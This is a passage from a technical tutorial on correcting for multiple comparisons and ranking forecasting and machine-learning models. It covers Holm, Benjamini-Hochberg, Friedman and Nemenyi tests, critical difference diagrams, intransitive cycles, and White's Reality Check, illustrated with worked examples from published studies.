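3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and reject that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

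| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Hypotheses rejected | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Holm's method rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects, and sometimes more, while still limiting the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis to 5%. To see why, suppose that four of the six null hypotheses are true. Before the method rejects its first true one, it can have rejected at most the two false ones, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most 4 × 0.05/4 = 5%. The same argument works for any other number of true hypotheses.

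The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds come from an estimate of the share of rejections that are false positives. If the analyst rejects every p-value up to 0.040, six tests would produce at most 6 × 0.040 = 0.24 false positives on average. With five rejections, the estimated share is 0.24 / 5 = 4.8%, which is below 5%. Because the method rejects the *k* smallest p-values for the largest *k* that qualifies, it can reject a p-value that is above its own threshold. For example, with two p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. The method rejects both because 0.04 is below 0.05, while Holm's method rejects neither because 0.03 is above 0.025.

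If any two of four models differ in mean loss, at most three of the six pairs can have equal mean loss. Juliet Shaffer pointed out in 1986 that the second threshold in Holm's method could therefore be 0.05/3 instead of 0.05/5. This works for tests of equal mean loss but not for the signed-rank test, because the loss differentials for A against B and for B against C can both be symmetric about zero when the differential for A against C is not. Suppose that the first two differentials are (1, 1), (0, −1) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. Each is symmetric about zero, but their sum, the differential for A against C, is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3.

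### Tests that share a model

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods allow any dependence between the tests. Benditkis, Heesen and Janssen (2015), in *The false discovery rate (FDR) of multiple tests*, note that the Bonferroni bound is sharp, meaning that the family-wise rate reaches it under some forms of dependence. Comparisons between ten equally good models come fairly close to the bound, with a family-wise rate of a little under 4% for Bonferroni's method under the assumptions that gave 63%. The method is more conservative when the tests are strongly and positively dependent, as when the analyst tests the same pair on both absolute and squared errors.

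The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests in 1995, and Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended it in 2001 to a form of positive dependence. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) defines this condition formally. Roughly, it requires that a higher p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes the other p-values tend to be lower.

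*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) explains that, for approximately normal test statistics, one-sided tests meet this condition if every true null's statistic has a non-negative correlation with all the others. One-sided tests of a new model against each of its rivals usually qualify, since a large loss for the new model counts against it in every comparison. An exception is a new model whose loss tends to lie between those of two rivals, because when it looks better than one, it tends to look worse than the other.

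These results do not cover two-sided tests between all pairs. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the method also controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests with any correlation. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproves this with an example in which the rate exceeds 0.0104 at a nominal level of 0.01. In the example, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls whose test statistics move with a common factor, and the other statistics move against it. The language model GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof.

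Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method that works under any dependence. It divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. For the six p-values the sum is 2.45, so the level falls from 5% to 2.04% and the method rejects only the p-value of 0.001. Holm's method rejects three, also works under any dependence, and gives a stronger guarantee. For 45 tests the sum is 4.39, so the false discovery rate of the original Benjamini–Hochberg method at the 5% level can't exceed 22%, whatever the dependence. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves a bound for normal tests that doesn't grow with their number. At the 5% level that bound is 41%, which is lower than the older bound only beyond about 1,900 tests.

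These are worst cases, and typical cases are much better on average. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 two-sided tests with 90% true nulls at a nominal level of 10%. With a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1 between tests, the average share of false positives stayed very close to the 9% that independent tests would give, but its standard deviation across data sets was about 5 percentage points. The 45 comparisons between ten equally good models have a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.3, so their share of false positives probably varies even more. An analyst who reports 20 differences at a false discovery rate of 5% therefore can't assume that about one of them is false.

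### Corrections and short records

Corrected thresholds can be lower than the smallest two-sided p-value that the signed-rank test can give, which is 2/2<sup>n</sup> for n observations. With 45 tests at the 5% level, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45 = 0.00111. With ten observations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00195, so the method cannot reject any hypothesis, however different the models are. With 11 observations, it is 0.00098, which is just low enough.

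| Models | Pairs | First Holm threshold | Fewest observations for any rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00111 | 11 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.00026 | 13 |

These minimums give the test almost no power. With 11 observations and 45 pairs, at least one model must beat another in all 11 for Holm's method to reject anything. A single loss, even by the smallest of the 11 margins, gives a p-value of 4/2,048 = 0.00195, which is too large for Holm's method to reject.

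Benjamini-Hochberg works better here because its thresholds rise with the number of small p-values. With ten observations, it can reject hypotheses if all the differences have the same sign in at least two of the 45 pairs, since the threshold is then 2 × 0.00111 = 0.00222, above the smallest possible p-value of 0.00195. With nine observations, it needs four such pairs.

### Nine funds and 33 tests

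The definition of the family can matter a lot, as *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) shows. Xia, Zhang and colleagues tested a trading method on nine exchange-traded funds over 2021–2024 and compared it with 11 alternatives, some of them reduced versions of the same method. They scored each on annual return, Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation) and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). For every alternative and metric, they ran a one-sided signed-rank test on the nine pairs of scores.

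That makes 33 tests on nine pairs each. All 33 p-values are below 0.05, and 18 are printed as 0.00195, which is 1/512, the lowest one-sided p-value that nine pairs allow.

In the table for annual returns, seven p-values are 0.00195 and the others are 0.00391, 0.00586, 0.00586 and 0.00977. If these 11 tests are the family, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/11 = 0.00455. The seven smallest p-values are below it, and the other four are below their thresholds of 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's method therefore rejects all 11 hypotheses. It also rejects every hypothesis within the tables for the other two metrics.

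If all 33 tests form one family, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/33 = 0.00152. No p-value from nine pairs can be that low, so Holm rejects nothing, however well the new method performs. But Benjamini-Hochberg rejects all 33, because the largest p-value, 0.01758, is below 0.05.

Some of the printed p-values don't follow from the paper's scores. The new method beats one alternative, IPG, on all nine funds and all three metrics, so each p-value should be 0.00195, but the paper prints 0.00586. On the gold fund, the new method has a larger drawdown than another alternative, RARL, and the gap is the third largest of the nine, so it gets rank 7. The p-value for that comparison should be 19/512 = 0.037, but the paper prints 0.00195. Recalculating all 33 p-values from the rounded scores changes none of the results above.

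The right family of tests depends on the claim. The paper says that the method earns higher profit with lower risk. If that means beating an alternative on all three metrics, the analyst makes the claim only when all three p-values are low enough, so the extra metrics add no opportunities for a false positive. The relevant p-value for each alternative is then the largest of its three, which leaves 11 tests. Holm's method rejects all 11 null hypotheses, with either the printed or the recalculated p-values. If a win on any single metric would count, there are 33 opportunities for a false positive, and the correction must cover all 33 tests.

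A more serious weakness is that the nine funds are not independent observations. They cover the same four years, and three of them track US share indices. Treating those three as one cluster and flipping their signs together leaves seven clusters, which raises the lowest possible one-sided p-value to 1/128 = 0.0078. Holm's method would then reject no hypotheses, even within a single table.

### Choosing the family

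An analyst who wants to know whether any new model improves on the current one needs to compare each new model only with the current one. With ten models, this reduces the number of tests from 45 to 9 and raises Holm's first threshold from 0.00111 to 0.00556. The naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, is a common benchmark. Hewamalage and colleagues call comparison with such simple benchmarks essential. If a series is a random walk, the naive forecast is the best possible, and any model that appears to beat it does so by chance.

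The benchmark has to be fixed in advance. If an analyst ranks ten equally good models and then tests only the top-ranked against the bottom-ranked, the test uses the most extreme of the 45 pairs, so its false positive rate is the 63% calculated earlier. Testing the top-ranked model against each of the other nine, with Holm's correction for nine tests, is better but still has a family-wise error rate of about 15% under the same assumptions. Correcting for all 45 tests covers any comparison that the ranking might suggest.

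Comparing models on several losses, horizons or market regimes also multiplies the number of tests. Ten models at four forecast horizons make 180 tests, and the signed-rank test then needs at least 13 observations per horizon to reject anything after correction. If only one horizon matters to the user, the analyst can name it beforehand and present the others without claims of significance. Averaging the loss over the horizons before testing also keeps the number of tests at 45. Dividing the record into calm and turbulent periods is a bigger problem, because it doubles the number of tests and shortens each record. With eight turbulent months, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0078, so a Holm-type correction for 45 or more tests cannot reject anything in that regime.

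Researchers also disagree about whether to correct at all. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, recommend a signed-rank or sign test for each pair, with a correction for the family-wise error rate. They prefer these tests to the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks, because the p-value for A against B then doesn't depend on the other models. In their example, the p-value for the difference between two classifiers is 0.0002 whatever else is in the comparison.

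Adding other methods to a comparison can change whether the difference between two methods is significant after correction, even though the pair's own p-value stays the same. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) took four algorithms for classifying time series and added every possible set of four more from a pool of 19, which gave 3,876 groups of eight. They then applied Holm's correction to all the pairs in each group. The original four algorithms showed four different patterns of significant differences among themselves, although their scores never changed. These patterns appeared in 123, 680, 1,197 and 1,876 of the groups.

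The six p-values from earlier show the same effect. Suppose that 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040 come from the three pairs among models A, B and C, and the other three involve model D. Of the three pairs without D, Holm's method rejects only the one with p-value 0.012 when D is in the tournament, but it rejects all three when D is left out, because the thresholds are then 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues conclude that researchers should control the risk of false positives for each pair instead of for the whole study. A correction lowers that risk but raises the risk of missing real differences, and they see no clear reason to give one priority over the other. Someone who wants to report that a new algorithm is "not significantly" worse than the best existing one could also add algorithms to the comparison until the correction makes the difference insignificant. The correction would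 also have to count every variant that the researchers tried and discarded, which Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues consider infeasible.

The last point is a reason to be more cautious about the p-values. If a team tried 30 versions of its model on the test data and kept the best, the uncorrected p-value is too low, and skipping the correction makes that worse. The team doesn't need to count the versions if it scores the final one once, on data that nobody used to choose it.

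Their objection to family-wise control is stronger for a reader who had one pair in mind before seeing the results. If a buyer is choosing between two named vendors, the eight other models in the study are irrelevant, and the uncorrected p-value is the right one to use. A reader who scans 45 p-values for the small ones needs the correction. Authors can serve both readers by printing the uncorrected p-values and the number of tests next to the corrected results.

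### Faulty p-values

All these methods take the p-values as given. Urbano left multiple comparisons out of his study because a correction assumes the underlying test has the right false positive rate and can't fix one that doesn't.

Correlation between days can inflate the false positive rate by a larger factor after a correction, because corrections use the far tail of the distribution. When neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, a single test at the 5% level has the 26% false positive rate calculated earlier, about five times too high. Bonferroni's correction for 45 tests requires a z-score of 3.26. With that correlation, this is 3.26/1.73 = 1.88 true standard deviations, which chance exceeds 6% of the time instead of 0.11%, more than fifty times too often. The corrected tests would produce 2.7 false positives on average, compared with 2.25 for 45 uncorrected tests on independent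 days.

Bonferroni's correction also does too little when the differentials are skewed. In the earlier example with differentials of +1 and −9 and equal mean losses, correcting for 45 tests only lowers the signed-rank test's rejection rate in 50-day records from 97.5% to 77%. The analyst has to deal with correlation, clustering and skewness before applying any correction.

### Sizes and intervals

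A p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it, so a table of p-values can't show which differences matter. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a grid that shows the mean difference in performance, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the p-value for each pair of models. The table below shows part of their grid for five algorithms tested on 108 data sets. The differences are in the share of cases classified correctly.

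| Comparison | Mean difference | Wins / ties / losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET over ROCKET | 0.0119 | 63 / 10 / 35 | 0.0023 |
| MultiROCKET over H-InceptionTime | 0.0127 | 60 / 12 / 36 | 0.0149 |
| ROCKET over InceptionTime | 0.0041 | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime over InceptionTime | 0.0033 | 51 / 21 / 36 | 0.0489 |

The last row has a smaller mean difference than the row above it, but of those two, only the last row has an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. After Holm's correction for all ten pairs, only the first of these four comparisons is significant, although the second has a slightly larger mean difference. All four differences are about one percentage point or less, and whether that is worth the cost of switching algorithms is not a statistical question.

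A confidence interval shows both the size of a difference and its uncertainty. In the ten-day record from the section on p-values, B's mean absolute error is 0.94 higher than A's, with a 95% interval from the t distribution of 0.30 to 1.58. If A and B are two of ten models, the analyst may want all 45 intervals to be right at once with 95% probability. As Hemerik explains, the Bonferroni correction also applies to confidence intervals. Each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/45, or 99.89%, and the one for A and B widens to −0.39 to 2.27. This interval still includes a large advantage for A but only a small one for B. Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg have no matching intervals this simple, so an analyst who uses them can report uncorrected intervals and label them as such.

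The signed-rank test also gives a confidence interval for the pseudomedian. Leaving out the eight lowest and eight highest of the 55 pairwise averages in the ten-day record gives a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.50. The widest finite interval this method can give runs from the lowest average to the highest, −0.9 to 1.7, and has a confidence level of 99.80%. Correcting for 45 pairs requires 99.89%, so with ten days the corrected interval is unbounded.

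## Rankings built from pairwise tests and average ranks

Machine-learning researchers usually compare models on a collection of data sets called a benchmark. Because a grid of 45 p-values doesn't show which of ten models is best, they often rank the models instead and then test the ranking. Most who do this follow the procedure in Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Demšar surveyed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that almost all the significance tests were t-tests and that few papers corrected for the number of tests. For two models, he recommends a signed-rank test with one pair of scores per data set. For more than two, he recommends the Friedman test, followed by a second test to find the pairs that differ.

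### The Friedman test and the critical difference

On each data set, the best model gets rank 1, the second best rank 2, and so on, with midranks for ties. If *k* models have average ranks *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>k</sub> over *N* data sets, the Friedman statistic is

χ² = [12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × [*R*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *R*<sub>k</sub>² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4].

It is zero when all the average ranks are equal, and it grows as they spread apart. The null hypothesis is that the models are equivalent, so that every ordering is equally likely on every data set. The statistic then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. Because this approximation rejects too rarely, Demšar prefers a corrected version,

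F = (*N* − 1)χ² / (*N*(*k* − 1) − χ²),

which has an F distribution with *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) degrees of freedom.

His example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. The versions differ in which of two settings, *m* and *cf*, the researcher tunes:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Both settings tuned | 1.964 |
| Only *m* tuned | 2.000 |
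| Only *cf* tuned | 2.893 |
| Neither tuned | 3.143 |

These ranks give χ² = 9.28 and F = 3.69. The critical value of F at the 5% level is 2.85, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the four versions are equivalent.

To find out which versions differ, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. Two models differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference,

CD = *q* √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*)).

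The square root is the standard deviation of the gap when every ordering is equally likely. The multiplier *q* adjusts for the number of pairs compared. At the 5% level, *q* is 1.96 for two models, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten. For the four versions of C4.5, the critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The largest gap is 1.18, so the Nemenyi test doesn't show which versions differ, although the Friedman test shows that some do. At the 10% level, the critical difference falls to 1.12, and the untuned version is significantly worse than the two versions with *m* tuned.

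A critical difference diagram shows this result by placing each model at its average rank on a line and drawing a bar across each group of models that do not differ significantly. At the 10% level, one bar joins the three tuned versions and another joins the untuned version to the one with only *cf* tuned. The *cf* version is under both bars. According to Demšar, this means only that there are too few data to tell which group it belongs to.

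### Verdicts that depend on the other entrants

In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli and colleagues object that the gap between two models' average ranks depends on the other models in the comparison. Their example has five models and 20 data sets, with the same accuracies, in percent, on each of the first ten data sets and on each of the last ten:

| Model | Data sets 1–10 | Data sets 11–20 | Average rank |
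|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

A and B have the same mean accuracy, and each beats the other on ten data sets by the same margin. When only A and B are compared, the t-test, the sign test and the signed-rank test all give a p-value of 1. When models C, D and E are added, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, more than the 1.4 required for significance, so B ranks significantly better than A. This happens because C, D and E all fall between A and B on the first ten data sets, which puts A four places behind B, but none does on the last ten, where B is only one place behind A.

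A researcher could produce this effect unintentionally. Suppose a new model and an existing one each win on ten of 20 data sets, and the researcher also enters three weaker variants of the new model that always rank just behind it. The existing model then ranks fifth when it loses, while the new model ranks second when it loses. Their average ranks are 3.0 and 1.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.36 for five models, so the new model ranks significantly better despite the 10–10 split. With only two variants, the gap would be 1.0, below the critical difference of 1.05.

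Adding other models to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with 20 data sets, Benavoli and colleagues drew A's scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and B's from one with mean 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The sign test detected the difference 94% of the time. When they added three models that were far better than both, the test on average ranks detected it 4.6% of the time. The added models don't change the gap between A and B, but they make the variance assumed for that gap five times larger, because the formula treats all five models as interchangeable. That assumption is hard to defend, since researchers run the average-rank test only after the Friedman test has rejected it.

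The same assumption can raise the false positive rate. Suppose a fair coin decides, on each of 20 data sets, whether A is the best of five models and B the worst, or the reverse. The average ranks of A and B then differ significantly whenever one of them is best on at least 14 data sets, which happens in 11.5% of cases.

The problem also affects real comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 54 data sets. They compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version of it in each of the ten possible groups of four classifiers that include both. The difference between the two was significant in seven groups and not in the other three. They therefore prefer corrected signed-rank or sign tests on each pair.

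Many researchers have adopted this remedy but kept the diagram. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) describes the usual procedure in large studies of time-series classification, in which average ranks determine each model's position on the line and signed-rank tests with Holm's correction determine the bars. Because the positions and the bars are calculated differently, two models can be far apart on the line and still be joined by a bar, or close together without one.

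### Ordering the models by mean score

Even without the Nemenyi test, a model's position on the line depends on which other models are in the comparison. In an example from Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, replacing one classifier (ResNet) with another (STSF) reverses the order of DrCIF and InceptionTime and makes the difference between them significant, although neither model's results changed. The change in significance comes from Holm's correction, as in the previous section.

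Their alternative, the Multi-Comparison Matrix, is the grid of mean differences, win counts and p-values described in the previous section, with the models ordered by their mean score over all the data sets. A model's mean score does not depend on which other models are included, and neither do the three entries for a pair, since the p-values are uncorrected. Adding or removing a model therefore only adds or removes its row and column.

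Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also prefer the mean because ranks ignore the size of wins and losses. A model that usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot can have an excellent average rank. However, one data set with very large differences can determine the order of the means, and averaging makes sense only if the scores are comparable. It is reasonable for classification accuracy, which always lies between 0 and 1, but not for raw forecast errors in different units.

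### Three models that beat one another in a circle

Pairwise signed-rank tests are unaffected by other entrants, but they may not yield a ranking at all. Suppose that three models have the following losses on three types of day, and that a record of 600 days has 200 of each type:

| Type of day | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

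All three models have a mean loss of 2. A's loss is 1 lower than B's on 400 days and 2 higher on 200 days. The 400 small differentials share ranks 1 to 400, so each gets the average, 200.5, and the 200 large ones each get 500.5. The rank sums are 80,200 in A's favour and 100,100 in B's. With the variance adjusted for ties, *z* is 2.45 and the p-value is 0.014, so B is significantly better than A.

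The other two pairs have the same differentials with the models' roles exchanged:

| Test | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? | p-value for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | neither | neither | neither | 1 |
| Sign test | A | B | C | below 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| Signed-rank test | B | C | A | 0.014 |

The signed-rank test gives a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. All three results remain significant after Holm's correction, whose lowest threshold for three tests is 0.0167. The sign test gives the opposite cycle, because in each pair the model that the signed-rank test ranks lower has the smaller loss on two days out of three.

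Both cycles would become more significant in a longer record with the same proportions. The sign test compares losses on one day, while the signed-rank test in effect compares total losses over two. In a long record with these proportions, A beats B on a single day with probability 2/3, but B has the lower total over two random days with probability 5/9. The signed-rank cycle requires at least one of the three differentials to be asymmetric. If all three were symmetric, each pseudomedian would equal the difference in mean loss, and mean losses can't form a cycle.

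Statisticians and voting theorists have long known of such cycles. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that a three-way cycle is the local form of the Condorcet paradox, in which one majority of voters prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. It also notes that any longer cycle contains a three-way one. If every pair of models has been tested and each test found a winner, an analyst can therefore look for cycles by checking every group of three models. Ten models form 120 such groups.

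*Success-Odds* (2020) shows the same problem for the rank-sum test with three dice that beat each other in a cycle, each winning with probability 57%, counting ties as half. It suggests comparing each die with a mixture of all three, which makes them tie. Average ranks work similarly. A, B and C each rank first on 200 days, second on 200 and third on 200, so all have an average rank of 2 and the Friedman statistic is zero.

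An analyst who ran the Friedman test first would therefore stop before finding the cycle. But if a fourth model has a loss of 10 every day, the Friedman test strongly rejects and the analyst goes on to the six pairwise tests. The three tests against the fourth model have tiny p-values, which are compared with Holm's three strictest thresholds, so the three p-values of 0.014 are again compared with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's method rejects all six hypotheses, and the diagram shows A, B and C at the same point on the line with no bar joining them.

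Average ranks always give an order, but the order of two methods can depend on which other methods are included. Pairwise signed-rank tests don't have this problem, but they may not give an order. Mean losses avoid both problems, so they are the better basis for a ranking if the losses are comparable and a few extreme values don't dominate the means.

### Data sets as observations

Demšar notes that when each observation is a data set, the sample is usually well below 30 and can be as small as five. Having more days or series within each data set makes each score more reliable but doesn't add observations.

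He also argues that comparisons across data sets are simpler than comparisons within one, because results on different data sets are naturally independent. The results are independent only if the data sets are unrelated. Many forecasting studies use the four data sets ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2, which come from only two electricity transformers. ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same transformer, one hourly and the other every 15 minutes. Studies also often count each data set several times, once for each forecast horizon or base model.

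Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) examine the effect of this kind of repetition in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. They correct the forecasts of models that a user can't retrain, and test three correction methods on seven data sets with four base models, which gives 28 combinations. In the Nemenyi test, all three methods are significantly better than no correction when the 28 combinations are the observations, but only one is when the seven data sets are. Even seven overstates the number of independent observations, because four of the data sets come from the same ETT collection.

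An average rank can also hide large differences in how much a method changes the error on each data set. In the same study, two of the corrections have the same average rank of 3.714 among seven methods. One reduces the mean squared error on all seven data sets, by 2.8% on average. The other reduces it on five but increases it by 62% on one, so its forecasts are 7% worse on average.

The signed-rank test also has a problem when data sets use different units, because it ranks error differentials across data sets. Suppose B's error is larger by 0.3 gigawatts on an electricity data set, and A's is larger by 5 degrees on a temperature data set. The temperature differential gets the higher rank. Converting gigawatts to megawatts changes the electricity differential to 300, which then gets the higher rank. The Friedman test and the sign test don't have this problem, because they compare errors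 only within a data set.

A common way to remove the units is the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. However, the choice of naive forecast then affects the ranks. The logarithm of the ratio of the two models' errors avoids this, because any divisor common to both errors cancels.

Finally, it is less clear what the p-value refers to when the test uses data sets instead of days. A test on days concerns future days from the same process, but nobody draws benchmark data sets at random from a population of similar ones. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues add that researchers often choose algorithms and settings because they do well on the benchmark. They therefore treat the p-value as describing how consistently one model beats another on these data sets, not as a prediction about new ones.

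### How recent forecasting studies judge significance

Many recent studies still use Demšar's procedure on small collections of data sets. *RAID* (2026), which introduces a method for forecasting series with little or no history, compares 11 methods on nine data sets. Abu-Shaira and Shi (2025), in *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets*, compare eight regression models that learn from a stream of data. *RI-Loss* (2025) applies the procedure to ten forecasting models, and *The Statistical Significance of the Inclusion of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) repeats it for each error measure and horizon. *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset* follows the Friedman test with pairwise signed-rank tests and treats Holm's correction as optional.

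Other studies summarize results differently. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Complementor*, mainly count how often each model comes first, and report a signed-rank test in an appendix. *It's TIME* (2026) divides each error by that of a seasonal naive forecast and reports geometric means and average ranks. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap.

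The last column of the table gives the Nemenyi critical difference at the 5% level for a study of each size, whether or not the study uses that test. The figure for Shchur and colleagues treats each of their 100 forecasting tasks as an observation:

| Study | Models | Data sets | Main method | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 7 | 7 | Friedman and Nemenyi | 3.41 |
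| Abu-Shaira and Shi | 8 | 8 | Friedman and Nemenyi | 3.71 |
| *RAID* | 11 | 9 | Friedman and Nemenyi | 5.03 |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 | 8 | count of first places | 5.34 |
| *It's TIME* | 12 | 50 | scaled errors and average ranks | 2.36 |
| Shchur and colleagues | 21 | 96 (100 tasks) | bootstrap intervals | 3.13 |

In the smallest studies, the test can detect only very large differences. The seven methods compared by Kim and colleagues have average ranks between 3.14 and 6.00, a range smaller than the critical difference, so no pair could differ significantly. In the main experiment of *RAID*, the Friedman test rejects equal performance (p < 10<sup>−9</sup>), but the top-ranked methods are statistically tied.

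Signed-rank tests with Holm's correction would do no better here, because the smallest possible p-value with nine data sets is 0.0039 and Holm's first threshold for 55 pairs is 0.0009. They would do worse for the eight models of Abu-Shaira and Shi. The Nemenyi test separates five of the 28 pairs at the 5% level, but a signed-rank test on eight data sets can't produce a p-value below Holm's first threshold, so the corrected tests would separate none. Average ranks gain this power by using the results of all the models to judge each pair, so the comparison of two models also depends on which others are included.

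Counting first places has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues report that their model comes first in 47 of 80 table cells, against 19 for the runner-up. The cells cover eight data sets, two error measures, and four horizons plus their average, so a model can collect up to ten first places from a single data set. The count also depends on which models are compared, because two similar models split the first places that either would win without the other.

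Shchur and colleagues avoid most of this repetition. Their benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks from 96 data sets, and they don't reuse a data set at several horizons, since the resulting tasks would be correlated. For each pair of models, they calculate the share of tasks on which one beats the other and the average reduction in error. To get 95% intervals for both, they resample 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times. They reject the Nemenyi test because it is often too conservative and gives only a yes-or-no answer, not the size of the difference.

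For probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2 has an average win rate of 91.4% against the other 20 models, followed by TiRex with 83.3% and TimesFM-2.5 with 79.6%. Based on the intervals, Chronos-2 is significantly ahead of every other model, but there is no clear difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5.

The Nemenyi test would not have found a significant difference between Chronos-2 and TiRex. An average win rate is a rescaled average rank, and with 21 models a difference of 8.1 percentage points equals 1.62 ranks, about half the critical difference of 3.13. The results differ partly because the bootstrap uses only the two models' own results, which is an advantage. But each bootstrap interval also has its own 5% error rate, and 21 models make 210 pairs, so searching all the intervals for significant gaps brings back the multiple-testing problem.

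## Testing a whole tournament at once

The winner of a tournament usually looks better than it is. Suppose ten models are equally good, and their average losses are independent and have the same standard error. The winner's average will typically be about 1.5 standard errors below its true value, because the analyst picked it for being the lowest. With 100 models the gap is 2.5 standard errors, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. This part of the winner's lead disappears on new data.

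Testing the winner as if it had been the only candidate ignores the luck involved in being picked as the best. Suppose a bank picks the best of ten rival models and compares it with the current model in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If all 11 models are equally good, and their losses have equal variances and equal correlations, the result is significant 25% of the time. With 100 rivals, it is significant 56% of the time.

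*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines data snooping as using the same data more than once for inference or for choosing a model. White considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. Holm's method would control the resulting errors, but it has to allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests. White's method estimates that dependence from the data.

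### White's Reality Check

The Reality Check compares many models with one benchmark, which the analyst must choose without looking at the results. The null hypothesis is that no model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The procedure is:

1. For each rival, subtract its loss from the benchmark's loss on each day, and average these differentials over the record. Take the largest average.
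2. Draw a new sample of days in blocks, using the same days for every rival, and recalculate the averages.
3. Subtract each rival's original average from its new one, and take the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the original maximum.

The subtraction in step 3 simulates the case where every rival is exactly as good as the benchmark. Drawing whole blocks keeps the correlation over time, and using the same days for every rival keeps the correlation between models. The correlation between models matters when they are similar. If 20 rivals produce almost identical losses, the best of them is little more likely to beat the benchmark by luck than a single rival would be. The one-sided threshold at the 5% level is then close to 1.64 standard errors, compared with 2.81 under Bonferroni's correction for 20 tests.

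Trading rules are a natural application because many people have tried many rules on the same price records. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998) use the Reality Check to evaluate simple trading rules in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*.

### Erratic and hopeless rivals

In 2005, the economist Peter Hansen published a refinement called the test of superior predictive ability. It divides each average differential by its standard error before taking the maximum, so that one erratic model can't dominate the result.

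Suppose a benchmark has two rivals. A steady rival's average loss is 0.20 lower than the benchmark's, with a standard error of 0.05. An erratic rival's average loss equals the benchmark's, with a standard error of 1.00. The Reality Check's statistic is 0.20. Under the null hypothesis, the erratic rival alone would show an advantage that large in 42% of samples, so the p-value is about 0.42. Hansen's statistic is 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the chance that either rival reaches 4 by luck is below 0.0001.

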